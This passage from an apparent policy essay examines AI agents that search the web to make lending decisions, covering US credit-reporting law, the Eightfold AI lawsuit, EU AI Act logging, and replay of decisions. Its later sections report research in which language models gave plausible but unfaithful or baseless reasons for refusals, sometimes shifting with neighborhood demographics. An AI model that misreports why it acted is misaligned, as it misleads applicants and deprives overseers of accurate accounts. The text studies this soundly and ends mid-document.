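| Access | The applicant can get a free copy of the report within 60 days, and the agency must disclose its sources on request | The applicant can ask in writing within 60 days for the nature of the information |
| Correction | The agency must investigate a dispute and correct or delete what it cannot verify | The Act gives no right to an investigation |

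Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports*, the lender in the first case must tell the applicant about the free copy and the right to dispute it. WFQA's *Obligations of Users*, a notice for businesses that use these reports, describes the second case, in which a lender relies on a third party that is not a reporting agency. The lender can easily meet its duty in this case while disclosing little. For example, Lender B could plausibly answer that the information was a civil judgment, without naming the court or the address on file.

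Even that duty might not cover the news story, because the provision covers information about the consumer's own creditworthiness, character or way of life, and the story was about a warehouse. The rule also applies only to credit, so an insurer or employer that searched the web itself would not have to give such an answer.

A legal duty of accuracy can depend on who does the search. In 2011, a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because a report from TransUnion, a national credit bureau, had flagged him as a possible match for someone on a US government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued, and a jury found that the bureau had failed to follow reasonable procedures to assure accuracy. The government list is public. If the dealer had searched it directly and made the same mistake, TransUnion's accuracy duty would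 not have applied to the dealer.

The Act also allows a company to obtain a report only for a permissible purpose, such as considering someone's application for credit. Lender B can therefore get the applicant's report but not one on the relative in the fundraising page, who has not applied for anything. This protects against some prying, but it does not restrict which facts about the applicant the lender may weigh.

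An agent could violate these rules even if no one at the lender intended it to. Many people-search websites sell profiles assembled from public records, and some forbid customers to use them for credit or hiring decisions. In 2012 one of these companies, Spokeo, paid $800,000 to settle federal charges that it had marketed profiles to employers without complying with the Act. If lender B's agent bought a profile of the applicant's relative from one of these websites, a court might decide that the lender had obtained a consumer report without a permissible purpose.

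### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

Many lenders would rent an agent instead of building one, and the supplier might then gather the information about applicants. A lawsuit about hiring software may help settle whether the Act covers such a supplier. On January 20, 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal. Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, had applied to PayPal the previous month and did not get an interview.

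Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) alleges that Eightfold combines applications with employers' records, its own database and information from third-party sources online. The software then gives each applicant a "Match Score" from 0 to 5 and ranks them for the employer. The complaint also alleges that Eightfold collects social media profiles, location data and records of people's internet activity. Akin Gump's summary of the case, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), adds that the software labels applicants with terms such as "team player" and "introvert."

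Kistler and Bhaumik argue that this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency. If so, the Act protects job applicants more than borrowers. An employer must tell applicants in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and must get their permission. Before rejecting anyone because of the report, it must also give them a copy and a chance to dispute it. With the same right, an applicant to lender B could have pointed out the namesake before the refusal. The plaintiffs say Eightfold did not ensure that employers took any of these steps. They also sued under a similar California law.

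Eightfold denies the allegations. A company spokesperson said, "We do not scrape social media and the like," and added that the software uses data that candidates intentionally share or customers provide (Kulp, 2026, *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool used by Microsoft*). In April, the company argued that it makes software for employers' internal use (MLex, 2026, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*). In its July reply brief, it denied compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports (MLex, 2026, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*).

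The complaint cites Eightfold's privacy policy, which lists LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow among the sources for candidate profiles, and its marketing material about learning from more than 1.5 billion data points. These documents do not prove that Eightfold added outside facts to Kistler's file. A company can train a model on a billion careers and then score an applicant from a résumé alone. The plaintiffs make their specific claim about Kistler's social media and location data "upon information and belief," meaning they think it is true but have no direct knowledge. They have never seen the file, and one purpose of the Act is to let people see such files.

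Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a law firm's survey, identifies three threshold questions: whether Eightfold is a reporting agency, whether its scores are consumer reports, and whether an exemption applies. National Law Review also raises the exemption as a possible obstacle for the plaintiffs. The exemption covers information solely about dealings between the consumer and whoever makes the report. If Eightfold did add material from LinkedIn, the word "solely" would make the exemption hard to rely on.

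In 2024 the CFPB issued guidance that supported the plaintiffs' reading. Under it, a company could be assembling or evaluating consumer information if it used data from public sources or other employers to generate scores, or if it collected consumer data to train a scoring algorithm. The bureau rescinded the guidance in 2025, which left the statute unchanged but removed an argument the plaintiffs could have used.

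Eightfold moved the case from state to federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on its motion to dismiss on August 4, 2026. She had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green described the case in September. Denying the motion would let the case go forward but would not establish what Eightfold collected.

TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should settle the matter, because applying decades-old reporting laws would stretch developers' responsibility too far. That worry is reasonable for software that only analyzes information an employer already has, but weaker if the supplier adds outside facts about a named person. In 2011, for example, Federal Trade Commission staff concluded that Social Intelligence, a company that searched the web for information about job applicants and sold the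 results to employers, was a consumer reporting agency.

Even if the plaintiffs win, they might learn less than they hope. Pauline Kim, an employment law professor, told Kulp that the Act would provide only limited transparency, probably too little to ensure that these systems are fair. One reason is that the right to dispute a report works best for facts. Kistler could show that a listed job was wrong, but she would probably struggle to disprove a score of 2.5 or the label "introvert." The Act also exempts "risk scores or predictors" from what an agency must disclose when people ask for their files, and Eightfold could argue that the Match Score is one.

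The system in this case also has less freedom than lender B's agent. According to the complaint, the Match Score comes from a fixed procedure. The software compares the résumé with the job description, calculates features such as overlap in skills and the candidate's likely future job titles, and combines them in a model trained on past hiring results. Eightfold advertises more than 50 variables. A court could order the company to list them, as it could with lender A's inputs.

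The insurance agent that Richardson and colleagues tested looked up missing facts only in simulated data that the researchers had prepared. We can learn little from either example about how an agent behaves when it can search anywhere for information about a real applicant. The lawsuit may still affect who builds such agents. If the plaintiffs win, a supplier that gathers outside information about applicants for many lenders may have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy and disputes, while a large lender that builds the same agent for its own use would not.

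### Human underwriters searched freely too

Loan officers decided for themselves what to find out long before AI agents did. An officer might phone an employer, ask about a gap in someone's work history, or remember that the applicant's brother had defaulted. Under Regulation B, this is a "judgmental system," meaning any way of evaluating applicants other than a statistically sound scoring system. Nobody has to approve the factors used in such a system beforehand, but according to the official commentary, the reasons for a refusal must relate to factors in the applicant's record "actually reviewed by the person making the decision."

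Lender B's agent seems to fit this category, so one could fairly ask why it should need a list of inputs when loan officers did not. A lender that has always relied on loan officers has no list to lose when it adopts an agent. It could even gain some accountability, since it can record an agent's queries more easily than an officer's hunches. Most of the losses described above are relative to lender A.

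But lawmakers were less comfortable with free human inquiry than this objection suggests. When Senator William Proxmire introduced the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1969, he described a company with files on 45 million people. The files covered drinking, marital trouble and adultery. According to the complaint against Eightfold, this information came largely from conversations with neighbors.

The Act gave people the right to see and dispute such reports. It also restricted the reuse of gossip. An agency that has gathered adverse information through interviews generally may not repeat it in a later report unless the agency has verified the information again or received it within the previous three months. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, partly because lenders had been discounting married women's incomes.

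A lender could still make its own inquiries about applicants, which was tolerable partly because loan officers had little time for it. Their limited time protected applicants' privacy, though nobody designed it to. A $15,000 loan might justify two phone calls by an officer, but an agent can run 30 searches on every applicant at little cost.

Officers also made different mistakes from one another. Suppose an applicant tries three lenders, and each has a 10% chance of confusing the applicant with a namesake. If the lenders make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three do so is 1 in 1,000. If they all use the same agent and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 1 in 10. National Law Review makes a similar comparison about discrimination: "Human bias is retail; algorithmic bias is wholesale." Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* warns that automated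 decisions can turn isolated compliance failures into systematic ones. But a supplier that finds a shared error can fix it for every lender at once.

A loan officer forgets most of what they learn about applicants but may remember enough about a disputed case to explain it. An agent does not remember a case unless somebody saves the record, though the company that runs it can store the data the agent collected indefinitely. According to the complaint, Eightfold can keep one applicant's data and use it to evaluate other people. A careless lender could end up storing a lot of information about its applicants with little record of how its agent used it.

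A supervisor or a court can also question an officer. A lawyer can ask the officer, under oath, why they checked court records for this applicant and whether the fundraising page mattered. The officer may answer wrongly, since people often misjudge their own reasons, but an officer who lies risks losing their job or being charged with perjury. An agent will answer the same questions fluently, but it faces no penalty for a false answer, and what it says may not describe what happened.

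The commentary's phrase about "the person making the decision" is hard to apply here. At lender B, that person is presumably the loan officer, who accepted the recommendation after reading only the agent's summary. A notice could accurately list everything the officer reviewed and still omit something that changed the agent's recommendation. A traditional underwriter had usually read the file or could ask the colleague who had.

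Age raises a similar problem. Regulation B lets a sound scoring system use age as a predictor if age does not count against older applicants. In a judgmental system, a lender may generally consider age only in assessing some other relevant factor, such as whether the applicant's income will last as long as the loan. To show that it followed this rule, lender B would have to know how its agent used an applicant's age that the agent had found on the web.

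### What an open search can find in an applicant's favor

A search could have helped the same applicant at lender A, where an unreported credit limit may have caused the refusal. An agent that could read the applicant's card statement would see the true limit and could notice the mismatch with the credit report before the lender refused the loan.

US law already requires lenders to consider some evidence of this kind. Under Regulation B, a lender that takes credit history into account must, if the applicant asks, also consider information suggesting that the history does not accurately reflect the applicant's creditworthiness. The landlord's letter about the flood could qualify if the missed rent payments were in the applicant's credit history. But the applicant has to know to ask, and someone at the lender has to read the letter. An agent could read such letters for every applicant and ask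 for them when a file looks odd.

Better agents should also make some of the earlier mistakes less often. A more careful agent might have opened the court file, found the defendant's middle name or date of birth, and discarded the judgment. It might also be better at ignoring planted instructions. Those improvements would make the decision more accurate, but they would not let anyone approve the sources beforehand or let the applicant see which pages the agent had read.

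A lender could get some of these benefits while keeping a fixed list. It could score everyone on the six inputs and send only the refused applicants to an agent, which could recommend approval but not add reasons for refusal. The commentary partly supports this, since a refusal based on a score may cite only scored factors. If the lender instead treats near misses as undecided and refuses some of them after a review, it must give reasons from both the score and the review.

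Applicants the agent could not help would then get the same notice as before and could check the same six facts. The arrangement would still favor people with helpful landlords and plenty of paperwork, so lender A would have to watch who benefited. The agent could also credit an applicant with a promotion that went to someone else with the same name. But that error would cost the lender money if the loan went bad, so the lender would have a reason to look for it.

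## Source lists, search records and replay as a substitute

If lender B wants its agent to keep searching freely and to recommend refusals as well as approvals, it needs other ways to get what lender A gets from six approved inputs. It could name the sources the agent may use, log every search, save a copy of every page the agent reads, and have a second system decide from the saved pages alone. A source list restores human choice at a coarser level, because people approve sources instead of individual facts. Separating the search from the decision can do the same, depending on what people allow the first system to pass to the second. Logs and saved pages leave every choice to the agent and help only after the decision is made.

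### Approving places instead of facts

A source list leaves the agent to choose which documents to read. Approving individual documents would be stricter, but it rarely works when one document leads to the next. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) proves this for a constructed case in which each record points to one of K others and the chain has D stages. An agent that picks each record after reading the previous one needs a number of reads proportional to D, but if it must pick them all at the start, the number grows like K^D.

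Suppose a business registry points to one of 20 counties, and that county's index points to one of 20 case files. An agent that follows the trail reads three documents. A reviewer approving documents beforehand would have to approve all 400 case files to be sure of including the right one. Real searches seldom require so many approvals, but a source list is a natural compromise. People approve the registry and the courts, and the agent chooses which of their documents to read.

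The list works best if software outside the model blocks every address that isn't on it. An examiner can then check the addresses in the agent's log against the list, as mechanically as confirming that lender A scored only its six inputs. If a named employee signed for each source, the examiner can also ask that person why, for example, a people-search website is on the list.

### Logging the search and saving the pages

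A log of lender B's search might look like this, with invented times and counts.

| Time | Search | Results | Pages the agent opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Employer's name | 10 | News story about layoffs |
| 10:02:38 | Applicant's name in the county court index | 1 | $3,100 judgment |
| 10:03:04 | Applicant's name and "address" | 10 | Two directory pages |
| 10:03:40 | Applicant's name and home town | 10 | Fundraising page |

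The address search is the most useful entry because it shows the failed check that the refusal letter left out. If the log also lists the 26 results the agent left unopened, a reviewer might find that one was a directory entry for a namesake.

A log has to connect these entries. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes logs that capture single calls to a model or tool from logs that tie the calls into one run. Four unconnected entries in a search supplier's records would not show that the court search came before the address search, or that both concerned the same loan. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise holds that an agent's audit trail must reconstruct a chain of decisions and actions as well as an output. That gets harder if the supplier's agent passes parts of the search to other agents. *Governed Auditable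 Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that no single log then captures the complete decision. Lender B would need a contract that requires the supplier to hand over all the logs.

A log may show that an agent opened a news story, but the newspaper may have corrected the story since. An evidence file solves this by keeping a copy of everything the system retrieved and used in the case. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a research tool that keeps an unusually full record. Before each call to the model, it saves all the text the model is about to receive. It also saves every tool call, and the agent is not shown that it is being logged. The tool records both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reports, because the same name may not always lead to the same model.

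Regulation B already requires US lenders to keep a consumer's application, and any other written or recorded information they used in evaluating it, for 25 months after they notify the applicant of the decision. A cautious lender would save everything. If Lender B discarded the fundraising page, arguing that the rule didn't cover it because it played no part in the evaluation, nobody could check that argument.

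Saving everything reduces privacy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a complete log can contain the personal data an agent retrieved, which makes it attractive to thieves. Lender B would be storing a relative's medical details for two years to show whether it had misused them. It could encrypt such pages and let only an examiner or a court open them. A tighter source list would be simpler, because the agent would never collect the page.

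### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" AI systems, which include most systems that assess a person's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires such a system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after its release, and oversee its operation. An amendment that the Council of the EU (2026) published in July delays the requirement for credit systems until December 2, 2027.

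The Act's definition of input data, which artificialintelligenceact.eu prints with *Article 12*, covers data that a system "directly acquired" as well as data that someone gave it. Web pages that an agent finds therefore count as input data, but Article 12 does not require credit systems to log their input data. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Those logs must include the database checked, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A log with the same contents would have been useful for Lender B, whose agent also looked for a match when it searched a court index for the applicant's name and could have found the wrong person.

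For credit decisions, most of the detail about what to log is still unsettled. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that Article 12 of the EU AI Act calls for "traceability" without defining it, and that a draft European standard on logging was open for comment until August 20, 2026. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) adds that the Act does not specify a log of an agent's session. Until a standard settles this, a lender could plausibly argue that a log of start times, model versions and errors is enough, even if it lists no web pages. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls fall short when people and AI share the work. At lender B, such a log would not show whether the loan officer opened any of the pages before accepting the recommendation.

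The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a company that uses a high-risk system to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, while a bank keeps them with its other regulatory records. The company must also make sure that the input data it controls are relevant. A lender whose agent searches the web freely could argue that it controls very little of that data, and it might then have a lighter duty than a lender that wrote a source list. Regulators can demand the logs from the system's provider, but Article 12 gives applicants no right to see them.

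### Whether the pages support the summary

Saved pages let someone check the summary that lender B's loan officer relied on, and several experiments suggest that the check is necessary.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) examined the citations in reports that 14 models wrote in response to 130 research questions. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page. But the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. At 77%, a summary with ten cited claims would contain two or three that its sources did not support. A loan officer who clicked on a few links to check that they looked right would probably miss the problem.

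The researchers then varied how many tool calls two of the models could make, mostly searches and page visits. The table shows the share of cited claims that the sources supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Two parts of the method probably make these figures look worse. A language model judged the claims and failed any it wasn't sure the source supported. The researchers also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Other tests gave better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that accuracy in an earlier benchmark, *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with a search tool. In another test,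 based on real user requests, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. *DeepResearch Bench* also found that Google's agent gave the most supported citations per report, about 111, but that a smaller share of its citations were supported than of Perplexity's.

All of these models are older than the best ones available now, and a short credit search is easier than a long research report. Even so, a lender should measure this error rate before relying on an agent's summaries, rather than assume that cited claims are correct.

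*DeepTRACE* (2025) distinguishes two measures that a lender could use. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement. Citation thoroughness is the share of all possible accurate citations that the text includes. In the paper's worked example, four of the text's seven citations are accurate and ten accurate citations were possible, so accuracy is 4/7 and thoroughness is 4/10. Neither measure would reveal something that the summary left out, such as a directory page that points to a namesake.

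### Records that a reviewer can check automatically

Some designers want agents to produce claims that software can check. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a standard format with four kinds of claim: measurement, inference, analogy and citation. A citation claim contains the source's address, the exact words the agent relied on, the time it retrieved them, and a digital fingerprint of the page. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters a single character of the page. To verify the claim, software fetches the page again, compares the fingerprints and looks for the quoted words.

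In Kadaboina's underwriting example, a measurement claim records an applicant's credit score and debts, and an inference claim applies a named rule to them. A citation claim points to the company policy that contains the rule. An examiner can rerun each step. If a language model made the inference, though, the rerun may give a different result, and the examiner has only a record of the model's input and output.

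This design would have been of limited help to lender B. The court record does show a $3,100 judgment against someone with the applicant's name, so a citation claim about it would pass. The mistake would be inferring that this person is the applicant. A correct citation of the news story would fail if the newspaper had since added a correction, because the page would no longer match the old fingerprint. The lender would still need its own saved copy.

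Pramāṇa is still a design. Kadaboina checked by computer that the rules for handling claims are consistent and ran the underwriting example on mock data. Kadaboina states that the accompanying experiment, which tested how well AI reviewers find bugs in code, does not validate the design. The paper overstates the legal demand for such records because it relies on the CFPB's 2023 circular and the 2011 model guidance, neither of which was still in effect when the paper appeared.

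### Separating the search from the decision

Lender B could divide the work between two systems. One would search the web, save pages and assemble the evidence file. The other would have no web access and would decide from the file alone. Before the decision, someone could inspect the file and remove the unmatched judgment and the mention of the family's church. The lender could also send the file to the applicant first, as employers must do with some background reports.

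The separation also makes decisions steadier, because the evidence no longer changes while the system is weighing it. *TaxoBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems find and organize research papers, ran each model three times. When the researchers supplied the papers, one of the main scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.43 percentage points for each of 12 models. Scores varied more when the agents had to find the papers themselves. These scores were averages over many tasks, and an average can remain stable even when individual results change considerably.

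How much human choice this restores depends on what the file can contain. If it can contain any text, it is in effect a very large text box for the second system. But the lender could require a form with defined entries, such as "unpaid judgments that match on name and address." People would then have approved the inputs again, although an agent would fill them in, and a scorecard like lender A's could make the decision. The form would again have no place for the landlord's letter about the flood. Adding an entry for "other relevant facts" would let the letter in, but also everything else the form was meant to keep out.

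The searching system would still have a lot of influence. If it reads 30 pages and forwards only five, the decision may depend on the 25 it discarded, so the lender should save those as well.

### Replaying the decision

With the file fixed, lender B can replay the decision, meaning it can run it again either unchanged or with one item altered. Suppose the second system receives the applicant's complete file 20 times and refuses 17 times. The lender then removes the court judgment and runs the system another 20 times, and it refuses 6 times. (These results are invented.) The refusal rates are 0.85 and 0.30, so the judgment appears to raise the chance of refusal by 0.55. The standard error of that difference is

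√(0.85 × 0.15 / 20 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 20) ≈ 0.13

and the 95% interval is 0.55 ± 1.96 × 0.13, or roughly 0.30 to 0.80. The judgment clearly mattered, but 20 runs cannot show whether its effect was moderate or overwhelming. The lender would need about 130 runs of each version to narrow the interval to 0.10 on either side.

Replay can also test whether the fundraising page affected the result. If the system refused 16 times out of 20 without the page, the difference in refusal rates would be 0.05, with an interval from about −0.18 to 0.28. The page may have had no effect, or may have changed the outcome in a quarter of runs. A lender would need many more runs before telling the applicant that the page played no part.

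In 3 of the first 20 runs, the system approved the applicant on exactly the same evidence, so the actual refusal was partly luck. Lender A does not have this problem. Kadaboina explains that commercial models can give different answers even at settings meant to remove randomness, partly because of how providers process requests in batches. Providers may also update a model without announcing it, so a replay six months later could test a different system. A lender that runs its own copy of an open model can at least keep the version fixed.

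Removing one source at a time can also mislead, as it can when inputs to a credit model interact. If the layoffs story and the judgment would each have been enough for refusal, removing either one leaves the refusal in place, so neither appears to have caused it. The lender can test combinations of sources, but four sources have 16 combinations, which require 320 runs at 20 runs per combination. Thirty sources have more than a billion combinations.

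### Why deleting a page is not enough

The judgment also affected what else went into the file, because it prompted the searches that led to the fundraising page. When lender B deletes the judgment, that page stays in the file, and so may the agent's note about the failed address check. An agent that had never seen the judgment might have looked into the layoffs instead and learned that they were at another site. The file has no page about that because nobody searched for it. The 0.55 therefore measures how much the judgment mattered to the second system, given everything else in the file, but not how the judgment affected the search.

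In *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) measured how much a research agent's early steps affect its answers. They ran the agent ten times on each of 20 questions, adding randomness at one step at a time. At the higher of two levels of randomness, two runs gave different answers about 55% of the time on average when the randomness was added at the first step, and about 35% when it was added at the third. An item that an agent finds early, as lender B's agent found the judgment, can therefore influence the answer largely by changing the searches that follow.

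To capture this effect, lender B would have to rerun the agent from just before the court search, with the judgment hidden. The agent would then make new searches, and the evidence file contains no results for them.

### Why repeating the whole search fails

The lender could run those new searches on the live web, but it would get today's results. *DR Tulu* (2025) sent the same 100 queries to Google twice. When the second round followed almost immediately, the two top-ten lists shared 7.67 results on average. After a week they shared 6.01. An applicant may complain after six months, when the overlap could be smaller still. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, repeated its queries about five hours apart because a gap of days would have mixed the system's randomness with changes in the underlying posts.

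That randomness is large even over short periods. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's research agent the same cybersecurity question ten times. They measured the overlap between two reports as the number of items they shared divided by the number of different items across both. The median overlap in cited web addresses was just over 0.01. A typical report cited 79 addresses, so two reports would have shared only one or two. The overlap in the organizations, products and other things the reports named was 0.12. *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision* (2026) ran the same task twice on four commercial tools and found that the sources from each tool's two runs overlapped by 11.8% to 28%.

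Open-ended questions exaggerate the problem, since hundreds of pages could be equally good sources for a report on cybersecurity. A search for one person in one county's records should be more repeatable, but answers vary even when a question has a single correct answer. In DR Tulu's test, a second run with GPT-4.1 changed 29.3% of 300 short answers. In another experiment by Zhai and colleagues, two runs disagreed 62% of the time, even with a search tool designed to return consistent results. Requiring structured notes and keeping only the early queries that several attempts had in common cut this to 38% and raised accuracy from 24% to 36%. Lenders can therefore make an agent more consistent without making it less accurate, but these methods left far more variation than they would accept from a scorecard.

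Lender B could still run its agent 20 times today with the judgment visible and 20 times with it hidden. Both sets of runs would use the same web, so the comparison would be fair and a good test of the agent, but it would not establish why the agent recommended refusal six months ago.

A source list can make a full replay possible if the lender can copy every source on it whole. Suppose lender B allows its agent to use the credit report, verified pay records and the county court index, and saves a copy of the index every night. The lender could later look up anything the agent might have searched for, as it stood that day. Nobody can save a copy of the whole web every night, so the lender has to choose between an open search and one it can fully replay.

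### Weight and omission

These measures are most useful for reconstructing how a decision was made. With a complete log and evidence file, lender B could show a court what its agent read, in what order, and from which sources. The file would also help the applicant correct the error, because it would show that the judgment matched the applicant by name alone.

The same file would not show how much each page influenced the decision. Replay can estimate that influence for the second system, with wide margins of error, but not for an agent that searches and decides at the same time. The agent's own explanation might provide this information if it were true.

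A record also does not show what the agent never looked for, such as the defendant's date of birth, which may have been in the court's case file and would have cleared the applicant. Lender A's inputs have the same gaps for every applicant, and anyone who reads the list can ask why rent payments are not on it. Lender B's gaps differ between applicants, and a reviewer has to think of a search before noticing that it is missing.

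The lender can require some searches in advance. For example, it could require the agent to open the case file and compare dates of birth before using any judgment against someone, then check the log to confirm that it did. People would then be specifying questions instead of facts, which works only for omissions they can foresee. Comparing many logs can reveal others. If the agent had opened the case file for 60% of applicants with rare surnames but only 35% of those with common ones, it would have skipped the check more often for the people more likely to be confused with someone else.

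## The system's own stated reasons as a substitute

A saved file shows what lender B's agent read but not how much each page affected its decision, so the obvious next step is to ask the agent. Lender A's software prints a stock phrase such as "length of employment," but a language model can answer in ordinary sentences. Lender B's agent could write to the applicant that a local newspaper reported layoffs at the applicant's warehouse and that a court record showed an unpaid $3,100 judgment under the applicant's name. The applicant would then know to ask whether the agent had the right warehouse and whether the judgment was against someone else with the same name.

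### Plausible, faithful and useful reasons

People can easily mistake a clear loan refusal letter for a good one because they confuse three claims about the reasons it gives. The reasons are plausible if a sensible reader would accept them as grounds for refusal, faithful if they correctly describe what drove the decision, and useful if the applicant can change the result by acting on them.

Suppose the fundraising page tipped lender B's agent toward refusal. Suppose also that lender B approves almost anyone who has a co-signer with good credit, which the agent never considered. The table compares three letters the agent might write.

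| Reason in the letter | Plausible | Faithful | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one year with current employer | Yes | No | No |
| A relative has large medical bills | No | Yes | No |
| No co-signer | Yes | No | Yes |

The applicant sees only the letter, so they can judge only whether the stated reasons are plausible. A loan officer who reads only the agent's summary has the same problem. Language models easily write plausible text whether or not it is true, and the letter about the applicant's short time in the job would probably satisfy everyone who read it.

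### Reasons that changed with the neighborhood

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined language models' mortgage decisions and the reasons the models gave for refusals. They started with real applications that US lenders had refused in 2023, all from neighborhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They copied each application and changed only the neighborhood's share of minority residents and its income relative to the metropolitan area, using values from a mostly white neighborhood in the same area with a similar income. Four small open models decided both versions of 8,373 applications and chose their reasons from the nine codes lenders use to report refusals to the federal government.

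Three of the models refused the minority-neighborhood version more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies. The two facts about the neighborhood changed the decision for at least a fifth of those applicants. No code covers the neighborhood, so the model had to cite something else, such as debt or collateral. Lenders cite these reasons every day, and a notice listing them would look normal.

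The researchers also compared the reasons in pairs where the model refused both versions. In the New York group, Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral for 39.7% of the originals and 25.4% of the copies, although the loan was the same size relative to the home's value in both. A version of Llama adapted for finance cited credit history for 52.6% of the originals from Black neighborhoods in Georgia and 45.9% of the copies, but the applications contained no credit information. Citing a reason with no basis in the file is arguably a bigger problem than the gap between the two figures, since the model did so for nearly half of the applicants in the white neighborhoods too.

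Another model, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions at almost the same rate, so an examiner who compared only approval rates would have found little wrong. But the model gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the originals from Hispanic neighborhoods in New York and 2.56 for the copies. It cited "Other" for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the copies. If the neighborhood did affect these refusals, "Other" might be the most accurate of the nine codes. But it gives the applicant nothing to check or dispute, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that it is close to the limit of what Regulation B allows, since the regulation requires specific reasons.

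Telling the models to be fair had mixed results. An instruction to ignore the neighborhood reduced Llama-3.1-8B's average gap in refusal rates from 12.0 percentage points to 5.6, but slightly raised Qwen2.5-7B's. A more general instruction to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 points to 6.8 and made its reasons vaguer for the people most likely to need them. For Black neighborhoods in Illinois, Qwen now gave fewer reasons for the originals than for the copies, but it cited "Other" for 68.1% of the originals, against 41.7% of the copies.

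These models are far weaker than the best ones available now, and they had no credit scores or employment records, which may have led them to rely on the neighborhood. The applications also included each neighborhood's minority share, which a careful lender would leave out. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a leading model would do with a complete file.

The method is more widely useful than the percentages. The researchers knew all eight facts the model had received, so they could tell that "credit history" was baseless. Lender A's list of six inputs allows the same check. Lender B would have to search each case's evidence file, and finding the judgment there would confirm only that the agent could have relied on it.

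### True reasons that leave people refused

A faithful reason can also be unhelpful to the person who acts on it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives an example from US public housing. Federal rules exclude a family that has more than $100,000 in net assets or owns a home suitable to live in. One family was ineligible on both grounds. A language model attributed the refusal to the family's assets and cited the regulation correctly. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

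Arunkumar states exactly when an explanation avoids this. A "reason" is a minimal set of facts that is enough for a refusal. An explanation offers a way out if the changeable facts it names include at least one from every reason. The family's assets are one reason and its home is another, so the explanation has to name both. Sometimes one fact is enough. In a set of rules for access to software projects, every reason involved the person's role, so a new role could remove them all.

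Lender A's scorecard has the same problem. Neither a longer time with the current employer nor a higher income could bring the applicant to 150 points alone, though together they could bring the score to 161. A letter that named only one of them would be true, but an applicant who changed only that one would still not be approved.

To measure how often models make this mistake, Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into software, three for US benefits and four for access to computer systems. In six of the seven, when there were several reasons for a refusal, fixing only one left the person refused at least 96% of the time. Twenty language models then explained the refusals. Most were given all 420, and some only the half with several reasons. The software checked whether changing the facts each model cited could reverse the decision.

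On refusals with several reasons, the five leading commercial models gave workable explanations 92% to 99% of the time, while the smallest open models did so 23% to 70% of the time. The commercial models' average fell to 84% when there were four or more separate reasons. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the results of all the weaker models by 14 to 61 percentage points.

A lender might have another AI system check the letters before they go out. Arunkumar found that the wording of the question makes a large difference. When three models judged whether the reasons were correct, they approved 84% to 89% of the explanations, and their ratings were barely better than chance at telling workable explanations from unworkable ones. When the best of the three instead judged whether acting on the explanation would succeed, it ranked a workable explanation above an unworkable one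 97% of the time.

Even an explanation that names the right facts may suggest the wrong change to them. Arunkumar asked three of the smaller models to tell people exactly what to change, then made those changes in the software. More than 80% of the explanations proposed a change specific enough to try, but only 17% to 21% led to approval. When 13 models, including two commercial ones, wrote directly to the person who made the request, their advice worked between 8% and 56% of the time.

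All of these tests required exact rules outside the model. The models could usually read those rules, and one of the strongest open models fell from 97% to 58% when it could not. Lender B has no such rules, and its agent weighs each case afresh. Nobody can look up what would have led to approval, and the agent's advice to the applicant is a prediction about its own future behavior.

Lender A could safely use a language model for part of the job. Its software would calculate which changes bring the score to 150, the model would turn them into a readable letter, and the software would check the letter's advice against the scorecard before anyone sent it. Arunkumar tried something similar with the three smaller models. When they received the complete list of reasons from the rules, 95% of their explanations, on average, could lead to approval.

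### What a model writes before it answers

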